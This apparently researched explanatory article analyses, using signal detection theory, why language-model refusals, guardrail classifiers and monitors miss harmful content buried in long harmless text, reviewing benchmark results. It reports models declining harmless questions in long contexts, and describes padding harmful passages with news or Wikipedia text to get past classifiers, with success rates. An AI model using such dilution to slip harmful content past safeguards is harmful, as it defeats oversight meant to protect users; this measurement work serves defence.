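# Why language models' safety checks weaken in long harmless text, and how far human vigilance research explains it

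## The problem, the two human effects, and how detection is scored

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have safety checks meant to keep them from helping with harm. These checks become less reliable when harmful material is inside a long stretch of harmless text. Psychologists have known for decades about a similar-looking weakness in people. Baggage screeners, radiologists and others who watch for rare signals miss many of them. The two weaknesses may share a cause, and whether they do matters in practice, because a remedy that works on an inspector's attention or expectations may do nothing for software.

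Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed the problem in a small test, reported in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They asked several language models to translate 94 hateful passages, with a safety classifier screening each request before it reached the model. When the classifiers screened each passage on its own, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, both from Meta, let no harmful translations through on any model, and the worst pairing of classifier and model let through about 5%. The researchers then put each passage second in a row of four, where the other three were ordinary news pieces of 250 to 350 words. With this arrangement, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, produced harmful translations for 87% of the passages when Llama Guard 2 screened the requests, and for 78% when Llama Guard 3 did.

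Those percentages count harmful translations, each of which required the classifier to pass the text and the model to translate it. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the informative case because it hardly ever refuses to translate such material, so nearly everything the classifier passes gets translated. Llama Guard 2 must have missed at least 87% of the passages. But OpenAI's Moderation API, which screened the same inputs, kept harmful translations to about 5% or less on every model.

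The hateful passages were identical in both conditions. In the longer one, the passage was surrounded by more text, no longer came first, and made up roughly a fifth of the material instead of all of it (passages in the researchers' full collection averaged about 311 tokens). Any of these changes might be the cause, and this test cannot separate them. The problem also occurs outside document screening. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

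### Three kinds of check and the text each one reads

A token is the unit of text a language model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces an answer, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents the user has pasted in. Padding is harmless text added around the item that matters, like the news pieces above. Engineers also use the word in a different sense, for the blank tokens that make inputs in a batch the same length.

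A model refuses when it declines to carry out a harmful request. Developers train this tendency into the model itself, mostly using example answers and human ratings of answers, so Chu and colleagues class it as an internal safeguard. Any refusal is simply the model's answer, with no separate verdict that anyone could inspect, and everything in the context can influence it.

A guardrail is a separate model that labels a prompt or response safe or unsafe, as the Llama Guard classifiers do. It reads the prompt when checking input, and the user's query joined to the model's response when checking output. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) formalises this arrangement. Some guardrails work while the model is still writing its response. The streaming type in *FreoStream* (2026) gives a verdict on every new token, based on the query and the response so far, and can stop the response partway.

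An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, running commands, opening files and sending messages. A monitor reads the record of the agent's work and flags harmful actions. Guardrails are poorly suited to agents. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that they are built on the assumption that harm shows up in a single prompt or response, whereas an agent can do harm through a sequence of steps that each look innocent. Somebody or something therefore has to read the whole record. Most of any such record is routine, so a monitor's input already contains harmless padding without an experimenter adding it.

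### Two ways in which people miss signals

The vigilance decrement is the decline in human detection as a watch goes on. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) traces the finding to the Mackworth Clock Task, in which people watched a clock hand for rare irregular movements and noticed fewer of them as time passed.

The low-prevalence effect is the human tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in a 2005 experiment. Misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Laboratory tasks typically put a target in half of all displays. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets are present well below 1% of the time in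 cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

Both effects seem to have a counterpart in language models. A long text resembles a long watch, and one harmful sentence among thousands of harmless ones resembles a rare target, though this second comparison confuses the base rate with the harmful share. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases, over many cases, that contain a target. If one document in a hundred contains a harmful passage, the base rate is 1%, regardless of how long the documents are. The harmful share is the share of the text within one input that is harmful. It is 1% for a 2,000-word document with 20 harmful words, and it doesn't depend on what other documents contain. Dilution means lowering the harmful share by adding harmless text to an input.

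In the translation test, every input contained a hateful passage, with or without news pieces around it. Adding the news pieces reduced the harmful share of the text to about a fifth but left the base rate at 100%, so a change in the base rate cannot explain that failure. The closest equivalent for an airport screener would be a bag with more belongings in it, rather than a long run of bags without weapons.

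### Sensitivity and criterion

To compare people and models, we need to score detection the same way for both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used, lets us do this. It is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates it with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive. Driving on a wet day is a hit, cycling on a wet day is a miss, driving on a dry day is a false alarm, and cycling on a dry day is a correct rejection. Some dry days start with dark skies, so no rule about the sky can eliminate both kinds of error. The commuter can only choose how dark the sky must be before driving.

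Applied to a guardrail, the theory assumes that every text yields some amount of evidence of harm, measured on a single scale. Harmful texts yield more on average, and the amounts for harmful and harmless texts follow overlapping bell curves of equal width. The guardrail flags any text whose evidence exceeds a threshold. Two numbers then describe the guardrail completely. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is how well it separates harmful from harmless texts, regardless of how readily it flags. It is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the guardrail requires before it flags a text. It is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks, so it is zero at the midpoint and positive when the guardrail requires more evidence and therefore flags fewer texts.

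A tester has to infer these curves from two measurable rates. The hit rate H is the share of harmful items that the detector flags (machine-learning papers call it unsafe recall), and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless items that it flags. The function z, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, links these rates to the curves. Given a proportion, it returns the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

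Put the midpoint at zero, so that the harmful peak sits at d'/2 and the harmless peak at −d'/2. The part of the harmful curve above the threshold is H, which gives z(H) = d'/2 − c. By the same reasoning z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other removes c, and adding them removes d':

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Suppose a guardrail catches 84% of harmful items in short texts but only 69% in long ones. At least three different changes could produce that drop, so we can't identify the cause from the drop alone.

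| What happened | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Long texts: curves move together, threshold stays at the midpoint | 69% | 31% | 1 | 0 |
| Long texts: curves stay apart, threshold becomes stricter | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Long texts: harmful curve slides towards the harmless one, threshold stays where it was | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

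We can distinguish the cases by their false alarms, which double when the detector loses sensitivity around a central threshold and fall by more than half when it only becomes stricter. Skinner and Giesbrecht criticize much of the vigilance literature for treating falling detection rates as falling sensitivity without the false-alarm data to show it.

A sliding harmful curve is a very plausible picture of padding. Added harmless text weakens the evidence of harm in a harmful input but barely changes it in a harmless one, so hits fall while false alarms stay level. The calculated c then rises even though the threshold hasn't moved, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint has shifted. *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making* calls the threshold's raw position the absolute criterion and c the relative criterion. Because a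 fall in d' can raise c in this way, it helps to check d' before reading a rise in c as growing reluctance to flag.

Very low false-alarm rates also make scores hard to interpret. If a detector already raises almost no false alarms, a stricter threshold can't reduce them much further, and Skinner and Giesbrecht note that its effect then can't be distinguished from lost sensitivity. A rate of exactly zero also makes d' impossible to calculate, because z(0) is minus infinity. Caruso and colleagues used a common rule that replaces zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of items tested. If there are no false alarms, this makes F equal to 1% with 50 harmless items and 0.1% with 500, so d' is about 0.75 higher in the larger test even if the detector behaves the same way. A usable test therefore needs many harmless items, including some difficult enough to cause occasional false alarms.

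The same scoring works for language models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark on when a model should call an external tool such as a search function. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate), at 0.65 and 0.64. Yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even where it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Gemma-2-9b therefore needs a looser threshold and Phi-3.5-mini a stricter one, which balanced accuracy does not show. The paper also warns that a criterion (c) calculated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark, so values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable. To measure the effect of length, a tester therefore has to compare the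 same harmful and harmless items with and without padding.

For refusals, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. They tested 13 models on the same requests with different system prompts. The average c was 0.30 when the prompt told the model to prioritise refusing and 0.55 when it told the model to prioritise answering, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Sensitivity (d') changed much less, with averages between about 2.25 and 2.46 for the kinds of prompt that differed reliably. At a d' of 2.4, raising c from 0.30 to 0.55 lowers refusals of unsafe requests from about 82% to 74%, and refusals of safe ones from 7% to 4%. Someone who saw only the unsafe requests might conclude that the model had become worse at recognising danger,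 even though only the system prompt had changed.

That study has two limitations. Because of cost, it tested the newest commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models. It also counted every response other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, even a clarifying question or a safe partial answer. A "miss" can therefore be good behaviour, so the hit rate understates how safe the answers were.

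### Where the threshold ought to be

A strict threshold is often the right choice given what the detector has to achieve, even though it has looked like a defect so far. We can use signal detection theory to work out when a strict threshold is right.

Take a text whose evidence is x, measured from the midpoint. With equal bell curves, that much evidence is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a harmful text as from a harmless one. Multiply by the odds of harm before anyone looked, p/(1 − p), where p is the base rate, and the result is the odds that this particular text is harmful. Flagging is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Solving for x gives the ideal criterion:

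c* = ln(β)/d', where β = [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive a more general version that also rewards correct decisions, whereas the version here assigns them a value of zero. They stress that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. A detector with a d' of 2 shows how much the choice of goal matters.

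| Base rate | Cost of a miss | c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | same as a false alarm | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | same as a false alarm | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 100 times a false alarm | about 0 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

When half the texts are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the ideal threshold is at the midpoint. If only 1% of the texts are harmful, β rises to 99 and the ideal threshold moves to 2.3 above the midpoint, where the detector catches one harmful text in ten.

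Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful. The strict detector catches about 10 of them, misses 90 and raises about 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. With the threshold at the midpoint, it would catch 84 and miss 16, but it would also raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. If all errors are equally bad, the strict threshold is the best choice for a detector of this sensitivity, even though it misses nine in ten harmful texts. It makes only slightly fewer errors than a detector that never flags anything, which would make 100.

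If a miss is instead 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the two ratios in β almost cancel (99 × 1/100 = 0.99) and c* returns to about zero. The errors made at the strict threshold are now as bad as about 9,000 false alarms, compared with about 3,200 at the midpoint. The more lenient midpoint is therefore the rational choice, even though only about one flag in twenty is correct and someone has to deal with the rest. By the same formula, the threshold belongs at the midpoint when a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 99 at a base rate of 1% and 999 at one in a thousand.

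Missing rare targets can therefore be rational under the wrong costs. An inspector who misses most of the few weapons may be alert and doing well at being right as often as possible, even though the airport wanted something else. The same could hold for a guardrail, although it isn't given an explicit list of costs. Its threshold comes from its training examples, the score its developers tuned it to maximise, and sometimes a setting that the operator can change. If that score was plain accuracy on mostly harmless traffic, we would expect a strict threshold.

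Sensitivity is also the divisor in the formula, so when harmful texts are rare, a loss of sensitivity makes the ideal criterion stricter. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, plots the ideal criterion against d' and calls the result the line of optimal response. At a base rate of 1% with equal costs, an ideal detector with a d' of 3 catches about 49% of harmful texts. With a d' of 2 it catches 10%, and with a d' of 1 practically none, because weak evidence can hardly ever outweigh odds of 99 to 1. If padding weakens the evidence, a detector tuned for accuracy should almost entirely stop flagging texts, and a tester would find both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion from the same cause.

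This suggests an order for diagnosing a check that fails in long text. The first step is to measure how far refusals fall as padding grows and how much guardrails and monitors miss in long inputs, counting false alarms in both cases. The next is to test the possible causes, which make different predictions. If something like the vigilance decrement is at work, detection should decline from early to late in an input or session even when the harmful share stays constant. If the rarity of harmful inputs is the cause, as rarity is for people in the laboratory, at airports and in radiology, changing the base rate across inputs should shift the criterion even when each input stays the same. If dilution is the cause, the loss should grow as the harmful share shrinks, and most of it should disappear when the harmful text grows along with the input. If a guardrail fails because its developers trained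 it on short texts, it should recover once they train it on long ones. These tests should come before choosing a remedy, including any method that has worked for human inspectors, because a looser threshold can correct a criterion that is too strict but cannot restore a check's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless text.

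## Measuring refusals as harmless text is added

To test whether padding weakens refusals, a tester repeats the same harmful request to a model and changes only the harmless text around it. The tester can vary the length of this text, but its kind and position also matter. A model may respond differently to random words than to an article on the subject of the request, and the request can come before or after the padding.

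When testers add harmless text, everything else has to stay the same, including the tools the model can use. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight freely downloadable models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, both as ordinary conversation and with tools and an instruction to use them. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in conversation and 10% with tools. All eight models refused less often with tools, even without added padding. A tester who compared a short chat with a long agent session could easily mistake that effect for an effect of length.

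### Why the test needs harmless tasks

The tester should put the same padding around harmless tasks that demand the same skills as the harmful ones. For every task, the tester records separately whether the model refused and how much of the task it completed. Both scores are necessary because a model may repeat itself, call the wrong tool or stop without refusing. If it completes nothing, it does no harm, even though it hasn't refused.

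*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in recent models that operate a computer through its screen. In its tasks, the agent can tell that an ordinary errand is harmful only by combining facts from different screens. For example, one page shows that a spa's hot tub runs at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each task also has a harmless version, such as the same errand with the tub at 32 °C. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did the harmful thing in only 0.2% of runs, but this is weak evidence of safety because in 93% of runs it looped until it had used up its 40 permitted steps. At low effort it did the harmful thing in 3.6% of runs and completed 84% of the harmless versions, which makes it the more useful agent and arguably the more informative safety result. None of these tasks had padding, so the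 problem can arise even without added text.

The opposite mistake is to interpret a model's breakdown as a refusal. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) filled models' contexts with an invented encyclopedia of star systems, guilds and creatures, then asked questions containing a false premise, which a good answer would correct. As the encyclopedia grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of questions Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer rose from 0% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000. Neither the text nor the questions contained anything harmful, so declining to answer did not prevent any harm.

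At 64,000 tokens, Haiku was already declining 70% of the false-premise questions but still answered nearly all of the plain recall questions correctly. A tester who used only easy harmless tasks would have missed the problem, so the harmless tasks have to be about as awkward as the harmful ones.

With both scores for both sets of tasks, the main possibilities look like this:

| What the padding does to the model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed |
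|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens its safety check only | fewer | more | same | same |
| Makes it more reluctant to act | more | fewer | more | fewer |
| Breaks it, and it fails without refusing | fewer | fewer | same or fewer | fewer |
| Breaks it, and it declines to continue | more | fewer | more | fewer |

A model that is reluctant to help and one that breaks down and ends up declining produce the same pattern, even across four numbers, so someone has to read what the model wrote to distinguish them. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that an automated judge may count both "I don't have the tools for this" and an objection to the harm as refusals, and they sorted refusals by the reason the model gave.

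Counting every non-refusal as a failure, as Gupta and Tanwisuth did, can make a model look much less safe than it is. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6-Luna gave successful harmful answers to 2.7% of harmful requests but explicitly refused only 46%. At least half of the requests therefore ended in neither a refusal nor a successful harmful answer. Counting these as failures would have put the failure rate at about 54%, roughly twenty times the rate of successful harmful answers.

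### Four agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of this kind in *When Refusals Fail*. They used AgentHarm's public test set, which has four versions of each of 44 harmful tasks, in eight categories such as fraud and disinformation. The agent works with simulated tools, so it can "post" a fake video without anything reaching the internet. The researchers chose the easiest version of each task, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to call, so that a model's failures would come from the padding rather than the task's difficulty. They also ran harmless AgentHarm tasks.

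They made four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- passages of fiction, unrelated to the task
- Wikipedia articles and textbook passages related to the task's category
- descriptions of other tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

Some of the other tasks were harmful, so this last kind doesn't count as harmless padding. The related articles are also doubtful, because an article about propaganda next to a disinformation task could itself prompt a refusal. Random tokens and fiction are the cleanest kinds, and most of the main results come from random tokens placed after the task. The padding was between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens long, except in one run that used 800,000.

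A language model acting as judge decided whether the agent had refused. A separate rubric scored each run from 0 to 1 for how much of the task the agent had completed. The researchers hid the padding from the judge, which was sensible because long text might have impaired the judge as well as the agent.

| Model (context limit) | Refusals of harmful tasks as padding grew | Score on harmless tasks |
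|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano (1 million tokens) | rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | fell from about 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast (2 million) | fell from about 80%, to about 10% or about 40% at 200,000 tokens | fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (128,000) | dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit | fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 (400,000) | stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

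Grok 4 Fast has two figures because the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10%, while its results section gives half the starting level. Both are large falls. With only 44 tasks, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 15 points, so the changes for GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast are too large to be chance, but the small dip for DeepSeek-V3.1 might be chance.

Refusals faded in long text for at most one of these four models. GPT-4.1-nano refused eight times as often with the longest of these paddings as with none, and GPT-5 hardly changed. Averaging the four models would have hidden the two largest effects, because they partly cancel.

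Grok 4 Fast showed the clearest fall in refusals in the study, but no clear rise in completed harm. Fewer refusals would be more worrying between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens, where the model could still work, but its score on harmful tasks stayed close to the unpadded level in that range. By 200,000 tokens it could not complete the harmless tasks either, and its score on harmful tasks had collapsed, with the sharpest drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

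GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are no more reassuring. Its score on harmless tasks halved over the same range. With 800,000 tokens of padding, it refused less than at 200,000 but performed even worse. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals, and Eliav's results make that more plausible.

The position and type of padding also changed the results, although here the researchers compared task scores rather than refusals. The scores of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast fell faster when the padding came after the task than before it. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and other tasks. A study that used only random tokens would therefore overstate how much ability this model loses in ordinary prose.

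An agent may refuse as soon as it reads the task, or only after making several tool calls. Both count as one refusal, even though a search or a message sent before a late refusal can already have done damage. Hadeliya and colleagues found that late refusals made up a larger share of refusals as the context grew, especially for Grok 4 Fast, so refusals can get worse even when the refusal rate stays the same.

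The study's results are safer to use for comparing each model with itself at different lengths than for ranking the models. Three of the four models ran through an intermediary service, which may apply its own safety filters. A different judge with stricter instructions scored GPT-5's responses, because GPT-5 often declined by proposing a harmless alternative and the usual judge missed these refusals.

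Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on models from late 2026. The nearest evidence is in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models that read both images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Each model received harmful requests about images, once without tools and once with tools for zooming, labelling, reading text and running code. With tools, the share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose for all 11, by 5.7 percentage points on average. It rose from 21% to 26% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 15% to 17% for GPT-5.4.

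Takehi and colleagues also found more failures in runs with more tool calls, and suggest that the accumulating outputs bury the original request. This is weaker evidence about length than it looks, because the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that is going to refuse has little reason to call a tool. The researchers also restricted this analysis to requests that the model had refused without tools, so the failure rate could only go up. When they replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image, the failure rate barely changed (34.0% with the real tool, 34.2% with the fake). This suggests that the act of using tools matters more than what the tools return, which fits the results of Rodríguez and colleagues. The researchers didn't include matched harmless tasks, so the test can't show whether the models also became less capable.

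### Harmful instructions with long documents

People more often give a model a document and ask for something based on it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 such cases. Crowd workers searched the web with keywords such as "money laundering" and assembled the pages into long texts, which average 5,424 words. For each text, they wrote three instructions that might lead a model to give an unsafe answer, and the researchers kept the one most likely to do so.

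The cases fall into seven safety categories: toxic content, biased opinions, physical and mental harm, illegal activities, unethical activities, privacy and property, and sensitive topics. They cover six kinds of task: question answering, generation, brainstorming, summarising, rewriting and role-play. An earlier benchmark, LongSafetyBench (2024), used multiple-choice questions. Lu and colleagues object that this format tests whether a model can recognise harm, but not whether it would write something harmful when asked.

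Of the 16 models tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safe responses in more than 55% of cases, at 78% and 77%. The rate was 40% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers removed the documents and gave the models only the instructions, every model gave safe responses more often, and the average rose for every kind of task. For question answering, the average was 46% with the document and 80% without it. For rewriting, it was 24% with the document and 63% without it.

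These differences come partly from the scoring. Lu and colleagues ran each long case twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both answers were safe. The short version needed only one safe answer. Passing twice is harder than passing once, so the long score would be lower even if the documents had no effect.

We can roughly correct for the rule that both answers must be safe by squaring the model's short score. If a model gives a safe answer 74% of the time and its two answers are independent, both will be safe about 55% of the time (0.74 × 0.74). In practice, a case that is easy in one order will usually be easy in the other, so the rule alone should lower the score by less than this. The squared score is therefore a low estimate of what we would see if documents made no difference.

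| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Square of that score | Safe in both orders with the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 81% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 54% | 40% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 55% | 13% |

The scoring rule could account for the entire drop in Mixtral-8x7B and most of the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It could account for at most 19 of the 61 points that Llama-3.1-8B lost. Long documents clearly made some models less safe, but the published differences overstate the effect, more for some models than for others.

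These documents were also on the same subjects as the harmful requests, so they weren't harmless padding. A long text about money laundering gives a model material to use when the user asks for help laundering money. To separate the effect of subject from that of length, Lu and colleagues took 400 cases and compared the original document with random words and with a document on a different safety topic, all of the same length. All four models in this comparison were least safe with the original document. The subject mattered more for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini than for the two Llama models, which gave fairly similar results with all three texts. For the Llama models, a large amount of text may have been enough to weaken safety, whatever its subject.

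Lu and colleagues also varied the length of the document in 200 cases. The Llama models became steadily less safe as it grew from 100 to more than 8,000 words. The two GPT-4o models lost most of their safety within the first 500 words and changed little after that. However, the researchers shortened documents by keeping the paragraphs most relevant to the harmful topic, so the shortest versions also had the highest share of relevant text. The GPT-4o result could mean that relevant material makes the models less safe and length adds little, which is how the researchers interpret it.

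*LongSafety* has no matched harmless tasks, so a model could raise its score by refusing everything. The models it tested are also old now. The benchmark is still useful because it found that the effects of length and subject vary by model, which a test with only one kind of text would miss.

### When the conversation itself changes

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI suggested that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long interactions. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The statement gives no failure rate, though OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) later estimated that newer models stayed over 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations.

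The developer's report of the problem matters because the developer can see how its product behaves in use. But a long conversation like this contains very little padding, and length alone may not explain why later answers are worse. The user reveals more over time, asks in new ways and may argue with earlier answers. The model's replies also enter the context, and one slightly careless reply can make another more likely.

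Tests with a hostile user also can't show what harmless text does to a model, because they measure how it responds to pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that refused at first became much more likely to comply when such a user persisted, but cautions that accumulated context may not be the sole cause. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measures how often an agent first refuses a harmful act and later carries it out.

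A long harmless history can make a model safer. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, had seven open models complete up to 20 routine tasks, such as checking an account balance, before a harmful request. All seven were safer after 20 tasks than at the start of a session. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 6% of the time at the start and 58% after 20 tasks, while the most cautious model, Gemma4-26B, went from 83% to 92%. Safety also rose by an average of 23 points on AgentHarm. Grok 4 Fast's refusals fell on the same kind of tasks, so the benchmark alone cannot explain why the results went in opposite directions.

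The researchers then kept the number of exchanges the same but replaced both sides of the conversation with unrelated random text, which is close to pure padding. Llama-3.3-70B gained 12 points, compared with 38 for the original conversation. Qwen3-30B lost 2 instead of gaining 20, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 24 instead of 14. For most of the models, much of the benefit came from the history's content.

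Some of the largest safety gains partly reflected a loss of ability. Llama-3.1-8B's safety on AgentHarm rose from 35% to 91% when Sun and colleagues kept the routine requests but replaced the agent's replies with short agreeable phrases. The same change lowered the model's score on API-Bank, a separate test of ordinary tool use, from 78% to 50%, because the model had learned from the conversation that it could answer a request without calling tools. Its API-Bank score rose from 79% to 87% when the history contained its own replies.

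## Measuring what guardrails and monitors miss in long inputs

A refusal test has to separate a model's judgement about harm from its ability to do the task. Guardrails and monitors are easier to test because their only task is to judge whether text is harmful. The tester inserts harmful passages into some long texts and harmless passages into others, then counts the flags in each set. Those two counts are enough to calculate d' and c.

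### Harmful passages in Wikipedia text

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues published LongGuard, a large test of this kind. They took short passages labeled safe or unsafe from 17 safety benchmarks. Some passages are users' requests and others are models' responses. They padded each passage with English Wikipedia text to one of eight total lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. They placed the passage at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

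Wikipedia has articles about poisons and massacres, so the padding might itself deserve a flag. To prevent this, the researchers ran several guardrails over the Wikipedia text and dropped every chunk that any of them flagged. This keeps the labels accurate but makes the padding blander than most real documents. A real 30,000-word document gives a guardrail many more chances to flag something innocent, so false alarms may well be more common in practice than in this test.

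The researchers tested 13 openly available guardrail models, two of them in two modes, for a total of 15 configurations. Each guardrail classified 2,200 harmful and 1,600 harmless inputs at each length. The average hit rate fell from 73% at 256 words to 23% at 32,768 words. Most of the passages are well under 256 words, so even the shortest inputs contained some padding, and the drop would probably be larger if measured against passages without padding.

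The models behind this average declined by very different amounts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B fell only from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to almost zero, flagging just 2 of the 2,200 harmful inputs at the longest length. Llama Guard 3 had already dropped from 66% to 38% at 1,024 words. PolyGuard-7B still caught 87% at 4,096 words, but only 50% at the longest length.

The paper reports that safe recall, the share of harmless inputs that a guardrail correctly passes, fell by 1.3 points on average, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3 points. Either change is small, and the researchers conclude that long text mainly weakens the detection of unsafe content.

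The average is near zero because false alarms became rarer in some configurations and more common in others as the inputs got longer, and the two changes cancel out. In 11 of the 15 configurations the false alarm rate fell, by about 8 points on average. In the other four it rose, largely because those models often produced outputs with no readable verdict. The researchers counted every such output as an error, whether the input was harmful or harmless. At 32,768 words, 40% of WildGuard's outputs and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's had no readable verdict.

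### From hit rates to sensitivity and criterion

Chen and colleagues don't report d' or c, but we can calculate both from their table. Take Llama Guard 3. At 256 words it flagged 66.14% of the harmful inputs and passed 92.12% of the harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate was 7.88%. On the standard bell curve, z(0.6614) is 0.416 and z(0.0788) is −1.413, which gives:

d' = 0.416 − (−1.413) = 1.83

c = −[0.416 + (−1.413)]/2 = 0.50

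At 32,768 words the hit rate was 14.50% and the false-alarm rate 1.75%. The z values are now −1.058 and −2.108:

d' = −1.058 − (−2.108) = 1.05

c = −[−1.058 + (−2.108)]/2 = 1.58

The same steps give the values below for seven of the configurations. Each cell goes from the shortest inputs to the longest.

| Guardrail | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% → 15% | 8% → 2% | 1.83 → 1.05 | 0.50 → 1.58 |
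| Llama Guard 4 | 56% → 7% | 7% → 1% | 1.59 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 1.83 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict mode) | 88% → 33% | 15% → 5% | 2.19 → 1.24 | −0.07 → 1.05 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (loose mode) | 57% → 10% | 4% → 1% | 1.96 → 1.04 | 0.82 → 1.78 |
| PolyGuard | 92% → 50% | 33% → 22% | 1.84 → 0.77 | −0.48 → 0.38 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83% → 32% | 11% → 5% | 2.20 → 1.15 | 0.15 → 1.03 |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% → 69% | 19% → 20% | 1.87 → 1.33 | −0.05 → 0.17 |

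As inputs grew longer, most of these guardrails got worse at telling harmful text from harmless text and flagged less readily. Ten of the 15 configurations gave almost no unreadable outputs and still raised some flags at every length. In all ten, d', which measures how well a guardrail tells the two kinds of text apart, fell by 0.7 to 1.1, and c, which measures its reluctance to flag, rose by 0.8 to 1.4.

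About half of the change in both d' and c for Llama Guard 3 had already happened by 1,024 words, when d' was 1.42 and c was 1.02.

GPT-OSS-SafeGuard mainly lost sensitivity. Its false-alarm rate hardly moved, and its small rise in c is about half its fall in d'. We would expect this if padding moves the harmful curve towards the harmless one while the threshold stays fixed. For Llama Guard 3, that mechanism explains only 0.39 of the 1.08 rise in c, and the other 0.69 comes from the fall in false alarms.

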